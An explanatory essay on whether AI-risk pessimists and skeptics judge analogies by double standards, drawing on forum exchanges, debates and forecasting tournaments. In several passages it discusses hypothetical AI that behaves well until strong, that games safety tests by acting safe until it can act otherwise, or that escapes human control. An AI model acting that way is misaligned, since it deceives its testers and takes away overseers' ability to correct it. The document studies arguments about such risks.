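# How often AI risk pessimists and skeptics apply double standards to analogies: the evidence

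## What counts as a double standard about analogies, and how its frequency would be measured

People debating whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction often use analogies. Nobody has yet built the systems that people worry about, so they are compared to existing things such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, chimpanzees, toasters and Google Maps. People who fear a catastrophe and people who doubt one accuse each other of picking apart the analogies they dislike while accepting the ones they like without scrutiny.

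No study appears to have measured how often either side applies double standards to analogies. The closest is *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), which used a group of language models to extract premises and conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted the conclusions into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral. It did not count how often speakers challenged an analogy or let one go by. People who accuse one side of a double standard are making a claim about frequency, but they usually don't give the definitions needed to measure it.

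### The two camps

Pessimists give a substantial probability to an AI-caused catastrophe, while skeptics give it a low one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the widest contrast between the two. It describes a 2023 adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree carry out together, with eleven participants from each side. The "concerned" group consisted of domain experts, and the skeptics were nine superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and two domain experts. At the start, the median probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% among the skeptics.

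The organizers chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and plenty of informed opinion lies between them. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on a similar question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Experts polled in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a median chance of 2% that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Among well-known individuals, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%.

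Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% is not clearly a pessimist or a skeptic. A study of double standards has to either choose a cutoff between the two groups or exclude people in the middle, and its result may depend on that choice.

Reputation is a poor guide to how much existential risk a person sees in AI. One of Rosenberg and colleagues' skeptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) names Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg among the critics of talk about existential risk. Mitchell calls the extinction claim very unlikely. But such critics often complain that the talk distracts from present harms, and a person could believe that while assigning almost any probability to extinction.

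### The parts of an argument from analogy

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different sets of things, so that people can carry inferences from one set to the other. For example, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming and which you may raise well, but which could still tear your face off as an adult (quoted from a podcast in Barnett, 2024, *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*).

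- The source case, the familiar thing that the argument starts from, is the chimpanzee. The target case is a future AI system.
- The known similarities are that people try to steer a mind unlike their own while it is still weak, and that it later becomes strong.
- The known differences include where the behavior comes from. A chimpanzee inherits its drives, whereas engineers choose an AI's training and can test the result.
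- The inferred feature is that good behavior early on does not guarantee good behavior later.

A disanalogy is a difference that someone offers as a reason to reject the inference. Many differences give no such reason, such as the fact that chimpanzees have fur and AI systems don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* says that differences weaken an analogy, and similarities strengthen it, only if they are relevant to the conclusion. It adds that nobody has found an acceptable rule for telling valid analogical inferences from invalid ones.

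Textbooks offer only guidelines for judging analogies, and the guidelines can conflict. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy for life on other planets. Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive because its conclusion was weak, and a weak conclusion needs less support. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the same argument because we know so little about the properties that might matter. Both considerations are standard, so two careful people can disagree about an analogy without either being biased, and anyone scoring the debate has no set of correct answers to compare their judgments with.

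The encyclopedia also distinguishes between using an analogy to show that a conclusion is worth taking seriously and using it to raise the conclusion's probability. The chimpanzee analogy serves the first purpose fairly well, since it illustrates how a well-behaved young system might turn dangerous. Showing that such a system probably will turn dangerous would take much more. A critic who faults the analogy for not showing this may be attacking a claim that the speaker never made.

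### Offering, challenging and demanding

People use "double standard" for at least three different behaviors, and Barnett's complaint against people who argue for AI risk covers all of them.

One is selective offering. A writer who wants to convey danger compares AI to a chimpanzee raised by people and leaves out the golden retriever, which people also raise. This is ordinary advocacy. It may mislead readers, but it shows little about how the writer would judge someone else's analogy.

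Selective challenging concerns how a reader responds to analogies. For example, a reader might object to comparing AI to Google Maps because programmers wrote Google Maps by hand, while nobody writes an AI's behavior that way. That objection is a good one, but the reader is challenging selectively if they don't also object to the chimpanzee comparison, where relevant differences are easy to find too.

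A person can also challenge both analogies and still demand more of one. Our reader might require proof that the same causes operate in both cases for the Google Maps comparison, but require only a possible story for the chimpanzee comparison. Counting the challenges would show one against each analogy and miss the difference. To detect unequal demands, a researcher has to record what the person demands in each objection, which takes more judgment than recording whether they objected.

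The measure below covers challenging, the easiest of these behaviors to count. A camp could score zero on it and still choose its own analogies one-sidedly.

### The scrutiny gap, with invented numbers

An analogy is welcome to a person when its conclusion supports that person's view, and unwelcome when its conclusion opposes it. The chimpanzee is welcome to a pessimist and unwelcome to a skeptic. For Google Maps it is the other way round. The scrutiny gap of a camp is then

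$$\text{gap} = P(\text{challenged} \mid \text{unwelcome}) - P(\text{challenged} \mid \text{welcome}),$$

where the first term is the share of unwelcome analogies that the camp's members challenge, and the second is the share of welcome ones. To compare the camps, compute the gap for each and subtract.

The counts in this table are invented, purely to show the arithmetic.

| Camp (invented counts) | Unwelcome analogies challenged | Welcome analogies challenged | Scrutiny gap |
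|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 points |
| Skeptics | 36 of 60 (60%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 30 points |

The pessimists' gap is 10 points larger, but with counts this small the difference could easily be due to chance. In this made-up case, both camps are equally hard on the analogies they dislike, and the whole difference comes from the pessimists being easier on the ones they like. A comparison of only how each camp treats its opponents' analogies would miss this difference.

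### Why a gap is not yet a double standard

Suppose that 30 of the 50 unwelcome analogies in the pessimists' row and 10 of the 50 welcome ones contain a serious error, and that the pessimists challenged exactly the flawed ones. They would have judged every analogy correctly by a single standard, but the gap between their challenge rates for unwelcome and welcome analogies would still be 40 percentage points.

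A camp can also apply a double standard when the gap is zero. Suppose it challenges 20 of 50 unwelcome analogies and 20 of 50 welcome ones. If 20 of the unwelcome analogies and 40 of the welcome ones are flawed, and the camp challenges only flawed ones, then it has challenged all of the flawed unwelcome analogies but only half of the flawed welcome ones.

Prior belief also matters, because a person with independent grounds for doubting a conclusion may have good reason to scrutinize an argument for it more closely. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) discusses the philosopher Thomas Kelly's defense of this habit as practically rational. But motivated thinking can produce the same pattern. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) note that rational and motivated learning often look alike from outside. A double standard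 is therefore the part of the gap that remains when the analogies are equally good and we have allowed for the extra scrutiny that the judge's prior belief justifies.

A more awkward problem is that analogies help sort people into camps in the first place. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, comparable to other software, while people in the other saw future AIs as uncontrollable agents, more comparable to species. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people contacted replied, so the sizes of the clusters mean little, but the pattern matters for measurement. Someone who became a skeptic because they considered the software comparison carefully and found it sound will now accept it and reject the species comparison. They add to the skeptics' gap even though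 they judged the analogy before they joined the camp. A test that uses the analogies that originally divided people is therefore almost guaranteed to find some gap.

### Three meanings of "how often"

The claim that pessimists "often" apply a double standard could mean that many of them do, that they do so in many of their judgments, or that the gap is large. These three measures can give very different results. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume for now that the invented analogies are all equally good and that priors play no part, so the whole gap is a double standard.

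Suppose the pessimists' 100 judgments came from ten people, who each judged five unwelcome and five welcome analogies. If each person challenged three of the unwelcome analogies and one of the welcome ones, all ten would have a gap of 40 percentage points. The totals would be the same, 30 of 50 unwelcome and 10 of 50 welcome, if four people challenged every unwelcome analogy and no welcome one, while the other six were even-handed and together challenged ten of each kind. In that second case, four people would account for the entire gap, and the claim that pessimists apply a double standard would be false of most of them.

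The share of judgments affected is smaller than the gap, though a headline could accurately report either. The pessimists' gap was 40 points. If they had challenged both kinds of analogy at one common rate between 20% and 60%, at least 20 of their 100 judgments would have been different. At a common rate of 20%, for instance, they would have made 20 fewer challenges to unwelcome analogies, and at 60% they would have made 20 more challenges to welcome ones. The skeptics' gap was 30 points, and the same calculation gives at least 18 of their 120 judgments, or 15%.

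### Why a list of attacks cannot supply the rate

Most of the evidence people cite in this dispute is a list of attacks on analogies, such as a pessimist dismissing the toaster analogy or a skeptic dismissing the chimpanzee analogy. Such a list leaves out the analogies that nobody challenged, which belong in both denominators of the formula.

In the invented data the pessimists made 40 attacks, 30 of them on unwelcome analogies. Three to one looks damning. But that ratio mixes two quantities:

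$$\frac{\text{attacks on unwelcome}}{\text{attacks on welcome}} = \frac{P(\text{challenged} \mid \text{unwelcome})}{P(\text{challenged} \mid \text{welcome})} \times \frac{\text{unwelcome analogies met}}{\text{welcome analogies met}}.$$

Suppose the pessimists make the same 40 attacks in each of three cases, 30 on unwelcome analogies and 10 on welcome ones. If they meet 50 analogies of each kind, the second fraction is 1 and they challenge unwelcome analogies at three times the rate of welcome ones, 60% against 20%. If they meet 150 unwelcome analogies and 50 welcome ones, they challenge 20% of each, so the gap is zero. If they meet 300 unwelcome analogies and 50 welcome ones, they are harder on their own side, challenging 20% of the welcome analogies and 10% of the unwelcome ones.

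Such uneven exposure is quite plausible. A pessimist who replies to critics on social media sees mostly unwelcome analogies, while one who writes for sympathetic colleagues sees mostly welcome ones. The two camps' arguments also appear in different venues. Swoboda and colleagues observe that arguments against existential risk from AI appear mainly in popular media and have had little rigorous academic treatment, while the case for taking the risk seriously has a large scholarly literature. A researcher who gathered one camp's attacks from journals and the other's from opinion pieces would be comparing venues with different norms of criticism.

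LawAI's catalogue of analogies, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, has the opposite defect. It surveys 55 analogies that people have offered for AI, along with some of their policy implications. Researchers could draw test items from it, but it doesn't record who accepted each comparison and who objected. To fill in even one row of the table above, a researcher needs to know which analogies particular people encountered, and whether and how those same people responded to each one.

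## Accusations and replies in published exchanges

Published arguments over analogies show which comparisons people object to, what standards they expect a comparison to meet, and how people accused of double standards defend themselves. They can't show how often double standards occur. Many of these arguments take place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two websites where people who worry about AI risk argue with each other and with visiting skeptics.

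### Barnett's case against the pessimists

In January 2024 Barnett listed ten analogies that he had come across in discussions of AI risk.

| Speaker | Source case |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | A superior alien species that we invite to be our slaves |
| Rob Wiblin | Octopuses that don't exist yet, which we can study only through their sea snail ancestors |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | An unseen actress who is playing a character |
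| Nate Soares | Apes that evolution selected for genetic fitness, and that became humans with other aims |
| Norbert Wiener | The sorcerer's apprentice |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nuclear war, which everyone loses |
| Joe Carlsmith | An engineered virus that gets out |
| Ajeya Cotra | A corporation whose aims differ from those of the people in it |
| Ezra Klein | Casting a spell without knowing what it will summon |
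| skluug (a forum user) | The film *Terminator* |

He called the list random, but every item makes AI look dangerous, alien or hard to control, and it includes none of the comparisons that skeptics use. He accepted that such analogies can explain an idea to a newcomer. He objected that they also give the newcomer a detailed picture of how future AIs will behave, when the speaker has no detailed model to support it.

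Barnett's main example is a podcast conversation between Cotra and the host, Wiblin. After Cotra offered the chimpanzee analogy, Wiblin guessed that people who don't worry must be thinking of something like a can opener or a toaster. He called that a little silly and tried a more sympathetic version, a tool that people designed for a purpose. Cotra suggested Google Maps, then rejected it because programmers wrote it by hand. Barnett thinks she was right to reject it, but asks why the chimpanzee analogy didn't get the same scrutiny, since he thinks a golden retriever would have been "equally valid".

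Cotra did apply different tests to the two comparisons. She judged Google Maps by where its behavior comes from, and the chimpanzee, with its inherited drives, would do badly on that test too. She used the chimpanzee only to show that a creature can seem tame and turn out otherwise. Barnett accepts that it shows this, and therefore that a misaligned AI (one with aims its makers did not intend) is logically possible, but he denies that it makes misalignment plausible. He makes the same objection to pessimists who compare AI training to human evolution when they could have compared it to learning within one person's lifetime.

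In the comments on LessWrong, Barnett said he gets "way more pushback" there for comparing future AIs to domesticated animals than he thinks he would get for comparing them to aliens. He found this irrational, since people know domesticated animals well and have never met an alien. He added that the individual objections might be perfectly good, and that he was complaining about their selectivity.

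This is weak evidence of a scrutiny gap. Barnett relied on a memory that he called unreliable, and it covered only half of the comparison. He imagined the other half, which was how people would react to the aliens.

### Replies to Barnett

Chris Leong answered on the EA Forum that nobody has ever accepted every analogy, so rejecting some of them proves nothing. He agreed that it would be bad if pessimists dismissed analogies in general whenever one supported a conclusion they disagreed with and then relied on analogies themselves, but he doubted that they do. He guessed that Barnett had seen a pessimist answer a skeptic's analogy with "analogies are often misleading", and had mistaken a reminder to check that analogy for a rejection of all analogies.

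Barnett responded by pointing to his examples, the chimpanzee and human evolution. Both concern which analogy a speaker chose to offer, so they don't address Leong's doubt, which was about how pessimists treat the analogies other people offer.

Leong and Barnett also disagreed about the Google Maps comparison. Leong thought the podcast had handled the chimpanzee analogy well because Wiblin immediately raised Google Maps as an alternative. Barnett replied that the alternative was weak. He wrote that skeptics such as Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson do not think of AI as something like Google Maps, even if Holden Karnofsky had used the comparison in 2012. Leong answered that many people do think of AI as a tool. Both can be right, but if the unwelcome analogies that pessimists reject are mostly weak, a high rejection rate is little evidence about their standards.

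Barnett's charge of a double standard holds only if the golden retriever is as good a comparison as the chimpanzee, since preferring a better analogy is not a double standard. A commenter on LessWrong argued that the retriever is the more cherry-picked comparison, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, slowly and incompletely. Barnett replied that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behavior, whereas engineers do select AIs for it through gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a model's parameters during training). He concluded that there is no strong argument either way. This weakens his charge, because someone who finds the point about domestication more convincing can prefer the chimpanzee in good faith.

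The most thorough reply on LessWrong came from a commenter who is very probably Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a pessimist. He refused to rank source cases. He noted that physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, though the two are very different, because the comparison makes a specific point. Future AI, he said, is likewise similar to aliens, domesticated animals and large language models in some ways and different in others. So he would ask what point the speaker is making and whether the similarity supports it. He thought that people on all sides object to source cases without asking this, and that they should all stop. He also complained that Barnett had taken the ten analogies out of context, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone had misused them.

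In a comment on David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, "Steve" made the same argument and linked to his comments on another post. If he is right, a researcher cannot identify double standards simply by counting how often people reject "the alien analogy", because one person may accept it as a reason to expect surprises and reject it as a reason to expect hostility without being inconsistent.

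Another commenter objected more to comparisons with LLMs than to comparisons with aliens. The commenter argued that people know LLMs and so will become overconfident that familiar patterns will continue, whereas a comparison with aliens, which they know nothing about, leaves them expecting anything. Barnett answered that "alien" often calls up something specific, a Hollywood creature bent on extermination. Applied consistently, the commenter's rule would also count against comparisons with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, which are familiar enough. Whether someone applies it to those comparisons would be a fair test of whether they hold the rule or just like the result.

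The same commenter conceded that pushback is uneven and defended the unevenness. He said people have limited time, so they spend it on bad arguments for conclusions they think are wrong and don't challenge bad arguments for conclusions they accept. He expected this among people of every opinion. He added that silence is not a strong sign of agreement. This matters for measurement because Barnett's critics might have called the alien comparison poor too if he had asked them.

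He also argued that wrongly expecting a catastrophe causes delay and lost benefits, while wrongly ruling one out could kill everyone. Unlike the argument about limited time, which excuses uneven scrutiny by both camps, this one excuses it only by pessimists.

Other critics made the same charge against Barnett. His post describes a future in which AIs will be "born directly into our society" and keep hundreds of millions of people company. Thane Ruthenis objected on LessWrong that this reassures readers only because it makes them think of human children. Barnett replied that he had marked the passage as deliberately evocative and not as an argument, and he added a paragraph to the post to make this clearer. Manheim made a related complaint on the EA Forum about Barnett's claim that his picture was a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. He thought Barnett was relying on intuition,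 just as an analogy does, but had left the underlying comparison unstated. A count of explicit analogies would therefore miss some of what persuades people.

Manheim's post about biological risk challenges a comparison that his fellow pessimists use, but the differences he lists mostly make AI look worse. Pathogens attack bodies, which researchers understand increasingly well, while AI could also attack computer systems, infrastructure and governments. Health agencies have reporting rules and laboratory standards for pathogens, and he found little of the kind for AI. One reader concluded that AI risk is at least as bad as biological risk and in many ways much worse. Because the objection favors the pessimists, coding the post as "pessimist rejects welcome analogy" would wrongly count it as a case of Manheim being strict with his own side.

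### "But AI is different"

The EA Forum user AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, makes a broader accusation, which is that pessimists can escape any historical comparison by describing a future system powerful enough to break it. The post gives three examples:

- Skeptics say that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, so they can control AIs. Pessimists answer that slaves had human goals and limited power, and that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien.
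- Skeptics say that humans and chimpanzees don't strictly optimize for anything, so there is little reason to expect it of AI. Pessimists answer that enough intelligence will find things to optimize and ways around obstacles that we can't foresee.
- Skeptics say that current AI does not improve itself in a runaway loop, because computing power limits progress. Pessimists answer that a more advanced system would get around those limits.

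AgentMa calls this "disanalogy on demand". Nobody has specified the future system in detail, so people can say it differs from a slave, a chimpanzee or a current model in whatever way suits their argument. AgentMa concludes that "the premise cannot lose", and blames this for the gap between well-informed people who put the risk at 1% and those who put it at 50%.

AgentMa's accusation does not establish a double standard, which would require pessimists to reject unwelcome comparisons while accepting welcome ones that would fail in the same way. For example, if a superintelligence would be unlike anything in history, it would also be unlike an engineered virus, so a pessimist who rejects other comparisons for that reason should reject that one too. AgentMa does not examine how pessimists treat such cases, and quotes no pessimist making any of the three replies. A pessimist who refused all historical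 comparisons would fit AgentMa's description without applying a double standard.

The third example is also more open to evidence than AgentMa suggests. People can observe whether AI speeds up AI research, and a skeptic who relies on this not having happened by May 2026 has to reconsider if it happens later.

Vivek S, replying on the EA Forum, defended the pessimists' practice rather than denying it. He thought past technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy. He found the history of electricity, television and phones unpersuasive on whether AI will automate all human-level mental work, because AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing so. This at least gives a standard that could count against him: a comparison fails when the target has a relevant mechanism that the source lacked. He saw no good alternative to conceptual argument for judging how likely humanity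 is to lose control to AI, and he warned that people can easily be deeply confused in both directions.

An AI agent called Luci replied under the Substack copy of *But AI is Different*, after disclosing that it had a stake in the answer. Luci pointed out that the argument is symmetric: if nobody can justify treating AI as an exception to history, then grouping it with coerced populations or past panics about technology can't be justified either. Luci then argued that such wide uncertainty calls for caution, a separate step that needs the LessWrong commenter's premise about unequal harms.

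### LeCun's turbojets and other ordinary technologies

Much of the case against the skeptics concerns Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who puts the risk at about zero. In 2023 he compared worrying about AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, because turbojets did not exist yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. Fortune (2023) reported that he used the comparison to explain why people are anxious about AI, saying they struggle to imagine how technology that doesn't exist yet could be safe. He also told TIME that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without testing it. TIME's editors inserted a note that aviation became as safe as it is now through trial and error.

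LeCun holds stories about AI takeover to a stricter test than his own analogy between AI and turbojets. In a 2023 reply to the physicist Max Tegmark, which Zvi Mowshowitz included in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, LeCun wrote that until somebody has a semi-credible design for human-level AI, "we are discussing the sex of angels". The lack of a design is an equally large problem for the turbojet analogy, because if nobody knows how human-level AI will work, nobody can say how it will fail or that it will resemble an engine that engineers got right.

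A modest version of the turbojet argument still holds. Even if nobody can now explain how to make a technology safe, someone may eventually be able to. Like the chimpanzee comparison, this is a claim about what is possible. Both comparisons are weaker when people use them to argue about what will probably happen.

Pessimists also object directly to the comparison with aviation. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that the AI problem would resemble aviation if the Wright brothers had feared that airplanes might decide to fly safely until jets existed, and then all crash at once. Engineers can learn from a crash when the machine is not trying to get past their tests. A skeptical commenter replied that he doubted the assumption that AI would act as an adversary, and that AI had so far developed like a normal technology.

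LeCun was already arguing this way in 2016. In a Facebook passage he marked as not really serious, he wrote that building robots that take over the world would require a whole series of stupid engineering mistakes, and he compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that you can't turn off. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the passage in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* to answer it. Any car designer knows what brakes are, but pessimists deny that anyone knows what the equivalent is for a superhuman AI.

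The two sides may really disagree about whether anyone knows how to build a controllable AI. In *Munk AI debate*, Steven Byrnes (2023) writes that LeCun thinks he knows, at least in outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes thinks LeCun's method would produce AIs that pursue their own interests, and he expects that many of LeCun's other points would go away if Byrnes could win that technical argument. LeCun's fondness for comparing AI to turbojets and cars therefore need not come from a lax standard for analogies that suit him, since someone who believes AI can be controlled should find the car a good comparison.

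Byrnes also says that the danger from turbojets, like the danger from city fires, can be called either small or serious, depending on whether one takes the safety work for granted. Fires rarely destroy whole cities because fire departments and building codes stop them. An outside observer can therefore call the danger small, but the fire chief has to treat it as extremely serious. LeCun was counting on future safety work when he said there was no existential risk, while his opponents wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that somebody would do that work.

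### Past false alarms

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, which Byrnes was writing about, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark that AI poses no existential threat. LeCun listed earlier alarms that had proved unfounded: Socrates opposed writing, the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and people feared that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometers an hour. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) includes a transcript of a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in which LeCun again compared AI to the printing press. Belshaw liked the comparison and also praised LeCun's phrase "medieval obscurantism".

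Critics reply that the list suffers from survivorship bias because it contains only alarms that turned out to be false. It omits correct warnings, such as those that airships were too dangerous for mass transport and those about certain pesticides and food additives. To conclude that AI is probably safe, LeCun would need to know what share of all such warnings proved false, or have some reason to group AI with the technologies that turned out well. His defenders could say that he used the list only to introduce his technical arguments.

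In an EA Forum discussion of the debate, a self-described skeptic accused the pessimist who started the thread of applying the label "heuristic" selectively. The pessimist had criticized the skeptics for arguing from past overreactions, but Tegmark had also argued from history, pointing out that human weapons progressed from sticks to guns to bombs and that the number of people they could kill rose from dozens to millions. The skeptic thought both arguments were weak historical evidence that set up later arguments, and that both were fine to use.

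The pessimist replied that Tegmark had not used the history of weapons to argue that AI is dangerous, whereas Mitchell did seem to base her case on past mistakes. He said this criticism did not apply to LeCun, and admitted that he was biased and didn't have his notes with him.

This case is useful because one person judged comparisons from both sides of a single debate. He accepted a comparison to the growth of weapons and rejected one to past overreaction. His stated standard, that history may illustrate an argument but must not be the basis for it, could apply to both. A transcript would help show whether he applied it fairly, but would not fully settle the question, because how much a speaker relies on an example is a matter of judgment.

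### Corporations, for and against

In a Twitter exchange with Yudkowsky, LeCun also argued that people could manage AI through law, much as they manage corporations. Readers of Mowshowitz's post attacked the comparison. One wrote that the East India companies took over parts of the world. Another accused Shell of hiding what it knew about climate change, and Meta, LeCun's employer, of doing harm with its recommendation algorithms. Several said that a superhuman AI could outthink any corporation.

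Barnett also lists corporations, which Cotra uses to make the opposite point. She observes that a company often ends up pursuing something other than a simple average of what its people want. So pessimists accept corporations as an example of runaway goals but object to them as an example of successful control.

The two inferences are different, and the evidence about Shell supports one and counts against the other, so treating them differently does not by itself show a double standard. Cotra also took no part in the attack on LeCun, and a camp can be inconsistent even if none of its members is.

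The thread, on a site that leans toward the pessimists, also contains a challenge to a pessimist's comparison. Yudkowsky had argued that people don't add up to much more intelligence when they work together, and cited the chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large team led by four grandmasters. A reader who thought Yudkowsky had much the better of the exchange still rejected the comparison. He wrote that a side in chess makes one move at a time, while most economic work resembles an army, where more people can do more things at once. Another commenter thought the argument over corporate law was a distraction, and that the real disagreement was about how much warning people would get and whether companies like Meta would stop.

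### What skeptics demand as evidence

Byrnes's accusation against Mitchell is that she seems to require a mathematical model, already validated by data, for calculating a probability of human extinction. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships approaching Earth. Nobody would call that danger negligible, even though such a model of it would be impossible to supply.

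Byrnes then considers one possible reply, which is to build a model from the fact that species on Earth have sometimes wiped each other out, and test it on past extinctions. He thinks this would be a weak basis for predicting what aliens will do. But if it counts as empirical validation for the aliens, he argues, it should also count for AI, because future AI will have a lot in common with a new intelligent species.

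A skeptic is unlikely to grant that last premise, and could add that the fleet, unlike the dangerous AI, is visible. So Byrnes has not shown Mitchell accepting one case and rejecting an equal one. The case she would accept is one he imagined, and they disagree about whether it resembles AI. His argument does work against the bare demand for a validated model. The EA Forum skeptic defended Mitchell against a related charge, that she had dismissed her opponents' views as "ungrounded speculation" without argument. He said that she had given reasons after the phrase, even if the pessimists found them weak.

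Barnett has since become a target of the same complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered critics who had told them that their company's work would destroy the world. An EA Forum commenter objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence counts. Another wrote that some dangerous behavior may not appear until AIs are very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in current models, people dismiss the result as artificial. Skeptics who ask for experiments and then dismiss each one for being an experiment are making a demand that nobody can meet, but the second commenter named no one who does both.

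Accusations of inconsistency are often made by analogy. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had criticized the economist Daron Acemoglu for playing down future dangers from AI because it is already doing harm. Alexander pointed out that nobody would say we can stop worrying about famine in 2100 because climate change is causing hurricanes now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a reader named Eugene Norman replied that the comparison fails. He argued that future climate change is more of the same thing, while nothing guarantees that today's narrow AI leads to superintelligence. Alexander rejected this, starting with Norman's appeal to self-awareness. The charge was that skeptics reason differently about the climate and AI, and they could answer it only by finding a disanalogy, which looks from outside like more of the same double standard.

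### Reference class tennis

People on these forums use "reference class tennis" to mean an argument in which each side answers the other's set of past cases with one of its own. A commenter on Barnett's LessWrong post proposed as a rule that anyone who finds themselves playing it is making analogies, because hardly anyone disputes a good reference class. The same commenter admitted that they "saw red" when they read one of Barnett's comparisons, before remembering that provoking this reaction was more or less Barnett's point.

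A well-known exchange began in 2008, when Hanson forecast the effects of AI from earlier jumps in growth such as the Industrial Revolution, and Yudkowsky denied that these were a guide to an AI that improves itself. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on abstractions that nobody had tested on known cases. People still argue over Hanson's views. Under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a commenter argued that even the industries with the strictest testing, such as aerospace and medical devices, have constant software failures, and that most of their methods don't transfer easily to machine learning. The reply was that nearly every business tracks its revenue closely and would soon notice if its customers were leaving. The commenter was asking whether tests find faults, while the reply was about whether businesses lose customers over them, so each side could reject the other's industries without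 being inconsistent.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity and the internet. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can progress. The dispute is mostly about AI itself, not about whether either side's analogies are judged more leniently. One of the six objections comes closer to a complaint about unequal standards. It rejects the claim that some risks can be labeled "speculative" and then given low priority, and a pessimist might ask whether reassuring forecasts are ever labeled speculative too.

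Arguments over Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) were partly about whether today's models are a fair basis for analogies to future AI. Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects a critique for drawing too many conclusions from current LLMs and for treating their good behavior as meaningful. Barnett had asked how LLMs, which people already call AI, could be a worse comparison for future AI than extraterrestrials. A commenter, probably Byrnes, answered that it is a reasonable hypothesis that dangerous AI will resemble LLMs, but complained that people treat it as obvious. He applied the same standard to aliens, as a consistent pessimist should.

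Someone can reject a pessimist's analogy without being a skeptic. A reader responding to Astral Codex Ten's review of the book dismissed the comparison between halting AI and controlling weapons of mass destruction. He wrote that a halt would require the major powers not even to start on the most impressive systems, which he called a non-starter. Someone could agree with him and still accept Hinton's comparison of AI with nuclear war, because that comparison is about how bad things could get, not whether treaties work.

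### Who picks the examples

These exchanges show that some people do treat analogies selectively. Speakers on both sides offer a comparison that shows something is possible and leave the audience to conclude that it is likely. At least one commenter caught himself reacting to the conclusion of an analogy before he had considered the analogy's merits. In other clear cases, people resisted comparisons that helped their own side.

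These exchanges don't show how often double standards occur, because the accusers chose the examples. Barnett searched for pessimists' analogies and found ten. The commenter, probably Byrnes, asked him for a more even-handed set, arguing that everyone in every dispute sometimes misuses analogies. AgentMa wrote both the skeptics' arguments and the pessimists' replies. The readers who attacked LeCun's comparison to corporations were responding to a post by one of his critics, and some were more interested in his salary than in his argument.

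The same commenter said that LessWrong has partisans who vote down anything insufficiently gloomy, that the EA Forum may have unthinking partisans on both sides, and that Twitter has an endless supply of both. This is one participant's impression, but if it is right, comparing AI to domesticated animals would get a rougher reception on LessWrong than comparing it to aliens, even if skeptics elsewhere were just as hard on the alien comparison. A count of published accusations against each camp would mostly reflect where its opponents like to write.

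## What the forecasting tournaments recorded

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same questions of people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, and had them explain their forecasts. This avoided a problem with published exchanges, where the accusers chose which arguments to discuss. The written rationales contain analogies and reference classes (sets of past cases) on both sides. But the Institute's posts on AI mostly quote team summaries, which show which comparisons came up but seldom who made or rejected them.

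### How the tournament worked

From June through October 2022, 169 people made forecasts, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate or long-run risks in general. Bridget Williams gives these counts in a post for the Institute, but Rose Hadshar reverses them in another. The tournament's full report lists 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and Hadshar's own results include AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 she counts in total.

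Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, before the organizers brought the two groups together. In the last stage, they read another team's work and could revise their forecasts. Each team also wrote a wiki, which according to Williams contained the strongest argument for the team's median forecast and the arguments for higher and lower forecasts that the team found plausible.

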